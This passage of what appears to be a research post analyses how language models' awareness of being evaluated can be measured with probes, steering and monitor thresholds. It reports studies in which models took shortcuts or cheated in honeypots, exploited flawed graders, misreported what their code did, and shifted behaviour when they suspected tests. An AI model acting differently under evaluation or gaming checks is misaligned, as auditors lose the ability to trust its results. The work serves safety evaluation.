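In *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) varied a model's input continuously by blending two tokens. As van Rooyen describes the experiment, they mixed the tokens' input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them at the start of the network, in varying proportions. They then measured where the resulting activations lay between those for the two pure tokens. In early layers, this position changed smoothly with the mixing weight. From the start of a middle band of layers onwards, it switched sharply from one token to the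 other at a particular weight.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, gives figures from a separate experiment of the same kind. It used 1,000 questions, such as whether a blend of "lead" and "feather" is heavy or light. If h(w) is the activation for a blend with weight w on the first token, the recovered weight is

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

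This is 0 for one pure token and 1 for the other. Backour scored each layer by how closely α(w) followed w. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means a hard step at one half. The untrained models have the same architecture but random weights.

| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B | Untrained Qwen | Gemma-4-E4B | Untrained Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| 12.5% | 0.678 | 0.837 | 0.651 | 0.854 |
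| 25% | 0.507 | 0.873 | 0.385 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 0.464 | 0.824 | 0.539 | 0.825 |
| 75% | 0.391 | 0.774 | 0.461 | 0.790 |
| 100% | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.765 |

Training appears to produce most of the step. The step also forms earlier in the network and more gradually than it would if a single switch in the middle layers caused it, and in Gemma it is sharpest a quarter of the way through the network. Larger models are more step-like at the final layer, where the score falls from 0.632 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.130 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

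Test cues may not behave the same way. The model never meets a blend of "lead" and "feather" in ordinary text, and the step may come from the network correcting it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes activations that resist small disturbances, an effect known to grow with the number of layers the disturbance passes through. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers pull disturbed activations back towards natural ones. A mildly suspicious prompt, by contrast, is ordinary text and needs no correction.

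The internal signal sometimes stays graded when the evidence comes from ordinary context. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence keeps a running probability for each hidden state. Linear probes at each layer estimated these probabilities, and the probes at the best layers estimated them well on parts of the sequence not used for training. This task is closer to weighing cues that a prompt is a test than blending tokens is, though a probe trained on continuous targets will favour a graded direction if there is one.

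### A decision variable that stays graded

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* provides the clearest contrast with the token experiments. It tested four models that accept images, mostly on simple visual judgements such as which of two patches has more contrast. The researchers varied the evidence from ambiguous to obvious and recorded the difference between the logits of the two answers (a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities):

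LD = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

If LD reflects an underlying graded variable, choices and the average LD should both follow the evidence. Among images with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger LD in either direction should be more likely to be correct. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of LD should rise on correct answers and fall on errors, because an error on an easy image happens only when irrelevant details push the variable just past the boundary.

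Qwen 2.5 7B passed all of these checks on the three visual tasks. On the contrast task, the size of LD rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence when answers were correct and fell by 1.11 when they were wrong. The other models showed largely the same pattern, except that the error slope for Gemma 3 on contrast was flat. A pure two-state variable would fail the check at equal evidence, since LD would have the same size on every trial and could not predict which answers were correct. On more complex questions about blurred scenes, LD still predicted correctness, but on errors its size no longer fell as the images got clearer.

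A yes-or-no decision can still depend on a graded variable. When a model could withdraw its answer, its choices matched a simple threshold on the size of LD in 91.6% of trials.

The study measured only the output, so it can't rule out a step in an earlier layer. But it shows that a graded signal can reach the end of the network, so late layers don't turn every signal into a step. Whether a signal becomes a step probably depends on the kind of input as well as the depth.

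### One response curve per layer

These studies concern digits, tokens, artificial sequences and perceptual judgements, so they can't locate a step in evaluation awareness. The matching experiment would use the agent scenarios described earlier, each with seven cue levels and many variants that differ only in irrelevant details. At every layer, the experimenter trains a probe on levels 0 and 6 of other scenarios. The scores then need a common scale, because activations differ in size between layers:

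zₗ(x) = (sₗ(x) − mₗ,₀) / (mₗ,₆ − mₗ,₀)

Here mₗ,₀ and mₗ,₆ are the mean scores at layer l for cue levels 0 and 6. Fitting a response curve to z at each layer, with a separate crossing point for each scenario, gives one slope per layer. Since the prompts are the same for every layer, uneven spacing between cue levels can't explain why one layer has a steeper curve than another. Plotting scores from late layers against scores from early layers removes the cue scale from the comparison.

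Discrimination between neighbouring levels k and k + 1 is

d′ₗ,ₖ = (mₗ,ₖ₊₁ − mₗ,ₖ) / σₗ,ₖ

where σₗ,ₖ is the spread of scores among variants of the same scenario at those levels. An invented example shows why this is needed as well as the slope. The early scores rise evenly from 0 to 1 with a spread of 0.1, so d-prime is 1.7 for every pair. The late means are the early ones after two rounds of the sharpening function 3x² − 2x³.

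| Neighbouring cue levels | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means, early layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gap between means, late layer | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Late d-prime if the spread is 0.1 at every level | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

If sharpening scales the spread within each level in proportion to the gaps between levels, d-prime stays at roughly 1.7 for every pair. The late layer then has a steep curve but has lost no information about the levels, and a monitor could recover a graded estimate by inverting the curve. If the spread stays at 0.1, levels 5 and 6 are almost indistinguishable on that probe, and no rescaling of its scores will separate them. The experimenter should also train a new classifier for each neighbouring pair, in case the layer keeps the graded difference along another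 direction.

The main hazard, as the digit study shows, is a step that occurs where the written form changes. A cue series can have the same flaw if, say, the word "benchmark" first appears at level 4. Several series with different wordings would help, and so would a control series that adds similar text and formatting but no evidence of a test. Choosing a different layer won't solve the problem, since Devbunova's standard probe tracked format at all ten layers she tried, from layer 8 to layer 31.

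Probes at every layer also have to be trained on the same prompts. Nguyen and colleagues' layer-71 probe scored lower than their best ones, which they took as a sign that late layers encode the distinction less clearly. But that probe was also trained on a different dataset, which could equally explain the lower score.

Interpolation could help find the layers that produce a step. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) replaced a prompt's activations after the first layer with blends of two prompts' activations, in 50 even steps, and measured how the output changed. The same method could blend the activations of a test and an ordinary request with the same task. Reading out the activations at each later layer would then show where a smooth change becomes abrupt. The blends may trigger the same corrections as mixed tokens, so the result would need to agree with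 the curves from natural prompts.

The layer with the sharpest step may have little influence on what the model does, so finding a clear step would not settle which layer to monitor. In one Llama model, Cacioli pushed activations along the direction separating one-digit from two-digit numbers and measured the change in the model's confidence about which number was larger. The effect was 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, where the stretching was much more pronounced. Random pushes also had less effect at layer 16, so the push there may have been weaker relative to the activations.

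## Measuring how behaviour changes with the probe score

For an auditor, a step in the probe score matters only if the model's behaviour changes with it. The behavioural response curve gives the rate of some behaviour at each probe score s:

B(s) = P(behaviour | probe score = s)

The behaviour can be anything countable in a transcript, such as taking a shortcut or refusing a request. The examples in this section use probe scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more test-like.

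### Flat, gradual and switching curves

The rate of a behaviour may change gradually with the probe score, switch within a narrow range of scores, or stay flat. Cheema calls a flat rate "evaluation invariance", and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. If the rate stayed flat, an auditor could trust the results even when the model had recognised the test.

Errors in the probe also affect the shape of the curve. Suppose behaviour switches exactly where the model's true state passes 0.7, but the probe measures that state with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. Some runs that score 0.6 are then above 0.7, and some that score 0.8 are below it. If the true states are spread evenly, the share of runs showing the switched behaviour rises from 10% to 90% over a score range of about 0.26, which looks fairly gradual. If the probe's score is unrelated to the state that drives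 the behaviour, the curve is flat even when the model changes its behaviour completely.

The shape also determines how to summarise a whole suite of tests. A core requirement in the LessWrong post *a framework for eval awareness* is that an evaluation should elicit the same behaviour that the model would show in deployment. Let C(s) be the chance that a case with score s fails this requirement. In a suite of n cases, the expected share that fails is

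(1/n) Σᵢ C(sᵢ)

Looking up C at the mean score generally gives the right answer only if C is a straight line over the range of scores. The table compares a straight line, C(s) = s, with a switch at 0.7.

| Scores in the suite | Mean score | Cases changed, straight line | Cases changed, switch at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
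| Half at 0.05, half at 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% | 50% |
| All at 0.65 | 0.65 | 65% | 0% |

The first two suites have the same mean score, but if behaviour changes like a switch, half the cases in the second are invalid and none in the first are. The suite with the highest mean has no invalid cases. A developer who made the tests more realistic and cut every score from 0.95 to 0.75 would have gained nothing, but a further cut to 0.65 would make every case valid. A report on a suite should therefore include the distribution of scores and, if the curve is known, the average of C(s) over that distribution.

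### Scores and behaviour in ordinary runs

The easiest way to estimate the curve is to record probe scores and behaviour in the same runs. Heidari and colleagues did something close to this on 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, by comparing probe scores with their judge's ratings of verbalised awareness. Each model's best probe separated evaluation prompts from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. Within the MASK prompts, however, the absolute rank correlation between probe score and rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer.

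A correlation of 0.19 is less weak than it looks, because the judge rated nearly all outputs 0. If a share p of outputs shows the behaviour, and the score ranks those outputs above the rest with an AUROC of A, the rank correlation is approximately

ρ ≈ √(12p(1 − p)) × (A − 0.5)

For Qwen3-32B, p was 5.3%, so even a perfect probe would have reached a correlation of only 0.39. The observed peak of 0.188 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74. For Nemotron, p was 0.17%, so a perfect probe would have reached a correlation of only 0.07.

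The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence against the probes. In four of the six models, the probe's peak correlation was below that of the best of ten random directions. Only Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124) did better. The best of ten is a strict baseline, but these results give little evidence that the score predicts which prompts will make a model remark on being tested. They also cover only what models write about tests, as Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether the models were more honest at higher scores.

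Their check on the judge shows that the behaviour axis of the curve can also mislead. A second judge rated the same outputs from 0 to 100. For the Olmo models that had been through instruction training, it rated 57% to 67% of outputs above 0, usually at about 98, compared with 3% to 6% for the first judge. The researchers read 80 outputs that the second judge had rated 75 or more and the first had rated 0. Only four mentioned evaluation explicitly, and most of the others contained reasoning about an assigned role. A plot of these ratings would have shown two clear groups of "behaviour" that came from a loosely worded question to the judge. It is safer to use a behaviour that a program can detect, such as whether an agent opened a password file.

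The symbol that Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add when it recognises an evaluation, a section sign, is a behaviour of this kind. Their best probe, read just before the reasoning starts, gave very different results on the four benchmarks behind its median AUROC of 0.661:

| Prompts | Best probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 |
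| Triggers (agent tasks with test cues) | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with varied cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 |

The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, had a median of 0.717. The BBH figures mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe was at chance on the two sets built to study evaluation awareness. On those sets, a curve of the sign's frequency against this probe's score would be nearly flat, which an auditor could mistake for evaluation invariance.

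### Steering as a dose

Even a clear relationship in ordinary runs would leave the cause open. Prompts with high scores may also contain more harmful requests, for example, and a model may refuse them for that reason. Steering avoids this problem by changing the activations and leaving the prompt alone. If v̂ is the probe's direction, with length 1, and m is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, the experimenter replaces each activation h with

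h′ = h + αmv̂

The number α is the dose. Since s = h · v̂, the new score at that layer is s + αm, so the experimenter can shift the score by a known amount and observe how the behaviour changes.

Heidari and colleagues varied the steering strength α in steps of 0.2, mostly between −1 and 1, across many layers of four models. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating for verbalised awareness (on a scale from 0 to 3) by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering in the other direction had little effect, since the ratings were already close to 0. Qwen3-32B began to return empty answers when steered at some layers with a strength of 0.8. Strong steering can therefore change behaviour by damaging the model, so experimenters should check that the model can still do ordinary tasks at each strength, and steer with random vectors of the same length as a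 control.

Those averages, like a mean score, can hide a split between high and low scores. The researchers interpret an average above 1 as some verbalisation on any prompt, but an average of 1.5 could also come from half the outputs scoring 3 and half scoring 0. They also generated one answer per prompt at each dose with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt's curve can therefore jump from no remark to a remark even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because a remark only has to become slightly more probable than the alternative.

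Donnelly and colleagues steered with a direction built from the same 16 pairs of phrases that Heidari and colleagues used, such as "real user" against "AI evaluator". They tested one strength each way along it and also tried plain statements in the system prompt. The table shows how often the model added its sign.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is under evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
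|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |

The same dose of steering towards deployment nearly eliminated the sign on harmful requests, but on exam questions the sign still appeared 90.6% of the time. This difference would make sense if the exam questions started far above the point where the behaviour changes, though two doses aren't enough to tell whether the change is gradual. Telling the model that it was under evaluation also had little effect on some tasks. In a set of simulated workplace dilemmas, it raised the sign's frequency only from 0.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because the training contained few prompts of that kind.

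The same direction performed no better than chance as a probe, with a median AUROC of 0.485. Steering along a direction can therefore change a behaviour even when the direction doesn't predict it. One explanation is that natural prompts vary along the direction mostly for unrelated reasons, while steering shifts activations far enough to have an effect anyway. Successful steering is therefore not evidence that ordinary differences in the probe score matter for behaviour.

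Steering may also change more than awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) separates directions for recognising the situation from directions for choosing an action. In a model fine-tuned to behave differently under evaluation, steering along a recognition direction increased the evaluation behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks about tests. But in Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, steering along one direction could raise or lower awareness, yet it reduced harmful behaviour at every strength, so something other than the level of awareness was probably responsible. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem's early steering study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, also found effects that differed in size and direction between models.

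### Telling the model about the test

Changing the prompt is less precise than steering, but it keeps the activations natural. The line that peralice added to a honeypot cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate by 27 percentage points but Fable 5.1's by only 4. Without probe scores, we can't tell why the models differ. Fable 5.1's behaviour may barely change with the probe score, or the line may have moved its internal state without reaching the point where its behaviour switches. Fable 5.1 may also have already recognised the honeypot, so the line added no new information.

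The effect may be specific to one kind of behaviour. Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scoring rule in an ordinary programming benchmark, and it misreported what its code did in some honeypot runs. peralice tentatively believes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. An auditor therefore needs a separate curve for each behaviour of interest.

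Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used more than two levels. They put one of five cues before 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages, and counted refusals by four open-weight models. The baseline cue said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the other four added a note. The table gives the change in refusals for each note, in percentage points.

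| Note added to the baseline | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain sentence announces a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The average rises gradually with the strength of the cue. This is the closest published result to a dose-response curve for actual behaviour, but it can't establish the curve's shape. Each model gave one greedy response per prompt and cue, so each prompt either switched directly from compliance to refusal or didn't change. The smooth average could come from prompts that switch at different cues, as in the earlier example of 200 scenarios. The order of the cues also depends partly on their wording, since the tag and the plain sentence convey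 the same information but differ by almost five points.

### Awareness may need more than one scale

Hsu and Arnesen, of OpenAI, found that the agents they studied changed their behaviour when told the objective of an evaluation, but not when told only that they were being evaluated. Behaviour differed most between evaluation and production in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. If this holds more widely, a single score for "this is a test" omits the most important information, which is what the model believes the test's objective to be.

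A single awareness scale can hide the effect of awareness on behaviour. Suppose an agent handles 60% of safety decisions correctly when it doesn't suspect a test. When it does, it handles 80% correctly if it guesses the test's objective and 40% if it guesses wrong. If half its guesses are right, its average in recognised tests is still 60%, and its success rate plotted against the score from a perfect awareness probe is flat. If only a quarter are right, the average drops to 50%, and an auditor would conclude that awareness makes the agent less safe, even though its success rates after right and wrong guesses haven't changed.

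This may reconcile the OpenAI result with the other two. The line peralice used, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", hints at what is being measured. The strongest cue from Garg and colleagues explicitly mentions a safety evaluation. One could test this explanation by comparing peralice's line with a version that stops at "benchmark" and another that says the benchmark measures speed.

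*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), a study of versions of OpenAI's older o3 model, describes how a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but mistake its objective. For example, it can conclude that a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions rewards obedience. The researchers also found that the model's remarks about evaluation depended on what was at stake. They told the model in both versions of a test that it was being evaluated, but said in one that a high score would block its deployment and in the other that a low score would. Remarks about evaluation became significantly more common over training only in the high-score version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

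*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for separate scales. It sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being evaluated according to the kind of test they described. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The researchers then inserted remarks of each kind into reasoning that contained none, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction.

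A monitor could therefore use one probe for suspected capability tests and another for suspected safety tests. With scores s_c and s_s, a simple model of compliance is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b_c s_c − b_s s_s

where P is the probability that the model complies and both coefficients are positive. A single probe that responds equally to both kinds of suspicion measures roughly s_c + s_s. The same total can then go with a high or low P, depending on which part is larger. Rewriting a suite could also lower the total while leaving s_s, the part relevant to a safety test, as it was.

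Some researchers doubt that evaluation awareness affects behaviour much. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who added or removed remarks about being evaluated in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. But Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was injected.

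These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the models and behaviours differed. An average effect can also be small because opposite effects cancel, or because few prompts are close enough to a switch in behaviour for one remark to change the outcome. A model may also continue to recognise an evaluation after a remark about it is deleted from the reasoning. The limited-effect results are still a good reason to measure how each model's behaviour changes with the probe score, rather than assume that a high score means changed behaviour.

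### How to look for a switch

None of these experiments can tell a gradual curve from a switching one.

| Study | Levels of the test signal | Why the shape stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| peralice | 2 | Any shape fits two points |
| Hsu and Arnesen, statement of evaluation alone | 2 | Any shape fits two points |
| *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, inserted remarks | 2 kinds | The kinds are not degrees of one quantity |
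| Donnelly and colleagues, steering | 3 | One strength each way, applied at different layers |
| Garg and colleagues | 5 | One greedy response per prompt and cue |
| Heidari and colleagues, steering | 7 or more | One greedy response per dose, and only remarks counted |

A better design would use a few dozen scenarios, each written in several versions whose scores cover the range in small steps. The stated objective should be the same in every version, so that only the evidence that the scenario is a test varies. Since a prompt's score is the same on every run, the experimenter can run each version perhaps 20 times with random sampling and estimate the rate of the behaviour at that score.

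The next step is to compare how well a step function and a logistic curve predict held-out runs. Dong and colleagues did this for tool use, but here each scenario has its own crossing point. The step model has one rate of the behaviour below a probe score τᵢ and another above it. The logistic model is the earlier response curve with its upper and lower limits estimated from the data.

Suppose the true shortcut rates in one scenario are 82%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 18% at scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The best step model predicts about 67% for the first three and 24% for the last two. One run at each score favours the true curve over this step by only 0.14 nats on average. Twenty runs at each score raise that to 2.8 nats, or odds of about 16 to 1, and repeating this in 20 such scenarios gives 56 nats, which is overwhelming evidence. These figures assume the parameters are known, so a real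 study, which would have to estimate them, would need somewhat more data.

Comparing the logistic and step models can't easily confirm a switch, because a logistic curve with a very steep slope is practically a step. If the behaviour does switch, the two models will predict almost equally well, but they could also tie because there were too few runs. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how narrow a change counts as a switch. For instance, the middle 80% of the change might have to take up less than a tenth of the score range. With slope β, that width is 4.4/β, and its whole confidence interval should fall below the limit. Scores spaced 0.1 apart can't establish such a narrow width, so a second round needs extra versions of each scenario with scores close to its crossing point.

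Steering can supply those fine steps, since α can take any value. Before relying on it, the experimenter should compare steered and unsteered runs that have the same score. If the model behaves differently in the two, the score alone doesn't determine what it does, and a curve fitted to steered runs would mislead anyone monitoring unsteered ones.

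## Setting an alarm threshold from error costs and base rates

An auditor has to choose a probe score above which to stop trusting a transcript, even if they know exactly how behaviour changes with the score. Probe scores are noisy, so any threshold will miss some positive cases (test runs in which the model recognised the test) and flag some negative cases (test runs in which it did not). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate where to set it.

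### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The theory assumes that each case yields some amount of evidence x, here the probe score, and that the observer answers "yes" whenever x exceeds a criterion c. A "yes" to a positive case is a hit, a "yes" to a negative case is a false alarm, and a "no" to a positive case is a miss. In the simplest version, the evidence from positive and negative cases follows two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are d-prime apart. If x is in units of that spread and zero lies halfway between the means, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are

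H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Writing z( ) for the inverse of Φ, we can recover both quantities from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

An observer can adjust the criterion to suit the payoffs, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, while d-prime describes how well the evidence separates the cases. Similarly, raising a monitor's alarm threshold lowers both its hit rate and its false alarm rate, but only a better probe raises d-prime. For example, a monitor with a hit rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 14% has about the same d-prime as one with rates of 74% and 26%, so the two could be the same probe with different thresholds.

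### The best cut for given costs

Suppose that a case with a certain score has probability p of being positive. If a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, letting the case pass costs p × C_M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which false alarms cost four times as much as misses, so the threshold is 4/5. If misses cost five times as much as false alarms, the threshold is 1/6.

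Applying this rule directly requires a monitor that outputs calibrated probabilities, but they need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that farther away, it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. Only users who expect to move the threshold need accurate probabilities over a wider range.

For raw scores, the same rule takes the form of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often positive cases produce a given score than negative ones do. Under the equal-spread model it is

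L(x) = e^(d′x)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are L(x) times the odds before seeing the score. If r is the base rate, flagging is cheaper when

L(x) > ((1 − r) / r) × (C_F / C_M)

If L* is the right-hand side, the best criterion is c* = ln L* / d′. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) derive this criterion for general payoffs in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. In their version, the cost of an error is the difference between the outcomes of the wrong and right answers.

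This definition matters because correct alarms can have a cost too. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes an old scheme from weather forecasting research in which every alarm has the same cost, whether right or wrong, and every miss has a larger cost. If reviewing a flagged transcript costs 1 and trusting a spoiled one costs 6, catching a spoiled transcript saves only 5, so the ratio to use in the formula is 5 to 1.

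### One probe at three base rates

Take the probe from Nguyen and colleagues, whose AUROC of 0.816 corresponds to a d-prime of 1.27. That figure describes how well it separated tests from ordinary requests, and a probe might separate recognised from unrecognised tests less well, but it will do for an example. Suppose the model recognises 10% of tests and a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. Then

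L* = (0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 5) = 1.8

c* = ln 1.8 / 1.27 = 0.46

H = Φ(0.635 − 0.46) = 57%

F = Φ(−0.635 − 0.46) = 14%

Of 1,000 runs, 100 are positive, and the monitor flags 57 of them. It also flags about 122 of the 900 negative runs, so only about one alarm in three is correct. This share is low because a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, which makes a run worth flagging once its chance of being positive exceeds one in six.

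If the base rate falls to 1%, L* rises to 19.8. The hit rate drops to 4% and the false alarm rate to 0.14%, and about one alarm in four is correct. The monitor now rarely raises an alarm, because a probe this weak rarely produces a score high enough to outweigh odds of 99 to 1. Keeping the old threshold would be worse. The hit rate would still be 57%, but only 4% of alarms would be correct, and the total error cost would be about three times what it would be with no monitor.

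The table gives the total cost of errors per 1,000 runs, where one false alarm has a cost of 1. It also shows the cost at the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the convenient default in several of the probe studies.

| Base rate | L* | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are correct | Cost at the best cut | Cost at Youden's cut | Cost with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 | 4% | 0.14% | 24% | 49 | 273 | 50 |
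| 10% | 1.8 | 57% | 14% | 32% | 338 | 368 | 500 |
| 43% | 0.27 | 95% | 66% | 52% | 476 | 715 | 2,150 |

Youden's J is highest where the likelihood ratio is 1, regardless of the costs and base rate, so maximising it always gives this probe a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 26%. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this amounts to assuming a cost ratio of (1 − r)/r, where r is the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, J is the right rule only if a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, and at 1% only if it is 99 times as costly. Few auditors would consider a miss that much more costly because the model had begun to recognise fewer tests. Smits adds that developers who don't yet know the costs don't need a threshold and can report the AUROC instead. Reporting the AUROC would have been enough for most of the research on probes for evaluation awareness.

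The 43% in the last row is Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. At that base rate, the best policy is to flag most runs, and the monitor's total error cost is only a little below the 570 from flagging everything. AISI's figure for the same model was 96%, so an auditor should work out the threshold for a range of plausible base rates.

Probe quality matters at least as much. The best probe from Donnelly and colleagues has a median AUROC of 0.661, which corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.59. At a 10% base rate and with the same costs, such a probe would reduce the cost of errors only from 500 to about 468.

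### What the two errors cost

The ratio of 5 to 1 was an assumption, and the right figure depends on what the auditor does after an alarm. The auditor might discard the transcript. In one set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated. With this approach, the auditor loses a valid result whenever the alarm is false. The loss is small for one transcript among thousands but can be large when it affects a whole round of testing. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but saw so much verbalised awareness that it did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

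Discarding flagged transcripts can also bias the results. If an auditor drops them only when the model behaved well, on the grounds that bad behaviour is informative either way, the measured rate of bad behaviour goes up even if the flags are random. For example, if the model misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs and the monitor falsely flags 14% of the rest, the rate rises from 10% to 11.4%. The auditor should therefore decide whether to keep flagged transcripts without looking at how the model behaved.

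The auditor could instead redesign the test, but this takes much longer than rerunning it and may not remove what the model noticed. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, better test software mostly removed the cues in the environment, but models, when asked, could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary use by the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that this may be unavoidable, because many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. In tests of such tasks, even a correct alarm may lead the auditor to waste effort on the environment.

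The response to an alarm that takes the least effort is for someone to read the transcript. In the *Case-Study*, a prompted language model scans transcripts for signs that the monitored model suspects a test, and people review the ones it flags. The lower the base rate, the more of their time goes to false alarms. In work by Donnelly and colleagues, people checked 50 outputs that a judge model had labelled. They confirmed 14 of its 18 flags for one kind of awareness, recognizing that the prompt's purpose was evaluation. The judge missed no positive cases and falsely flagged 4 of the 36 negative ones, or 11%. But 28% of that sample was positive. With the same error rates, only half of the flags would be correct at a base rate of 10%, and about one in twelve at 1%. These projections are rough because they rest on just four false alarms.

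In a miss, the auditor trusts a good result from a model that was performing for the test, as could happen with the labelled version of peralice's honeypot. The harm depends on the decision that follows, and could be very great if the result supports releasing the model. But recognition does harm only when it changes the model's behaviour. If a spoiled result is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but recognition changes behaviour in only one positive run in ten, the average miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm. So the auditor also needs the behavioural response curve to set the threshold.

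### When positive and negative scores differ in spread

These calculations all assume that the scores for positive and negative cases are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions. It examined how well correct answers could be separated from incorrect ones by the average log-probability the model gave the tokens of its answer.

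One can test whether the positive and negative scores are equally spread by calculating the hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F) at many different cuts and plotting z(H) against z(F). If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the spread of the negative scores divided by the spread of the positive scores, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. In most combinations, the evidence for correct answers was therefore about 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as the evidence for incorrect ones.

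With unequal spreads, the usual replacement for d-prime divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads:

dₐ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the positive and negative scores. The AUROC is Φ(dₐ/√2), which depends only on dₐ, so probes with the same AUROC can have very different hit rates at a given false alarm rate. The table compares three invented probes that all have an AUROC of 0.816.

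| False alarm rate | Hit rate, equal spreads | Hit rate, positives wider (slope 0.6) | Hit rate, negatives wider (slope 1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 4% | 23% | below 0.1% |
| 14% | 57% | 65% | 47% |
| 66% | 95% | 90% | 99% |

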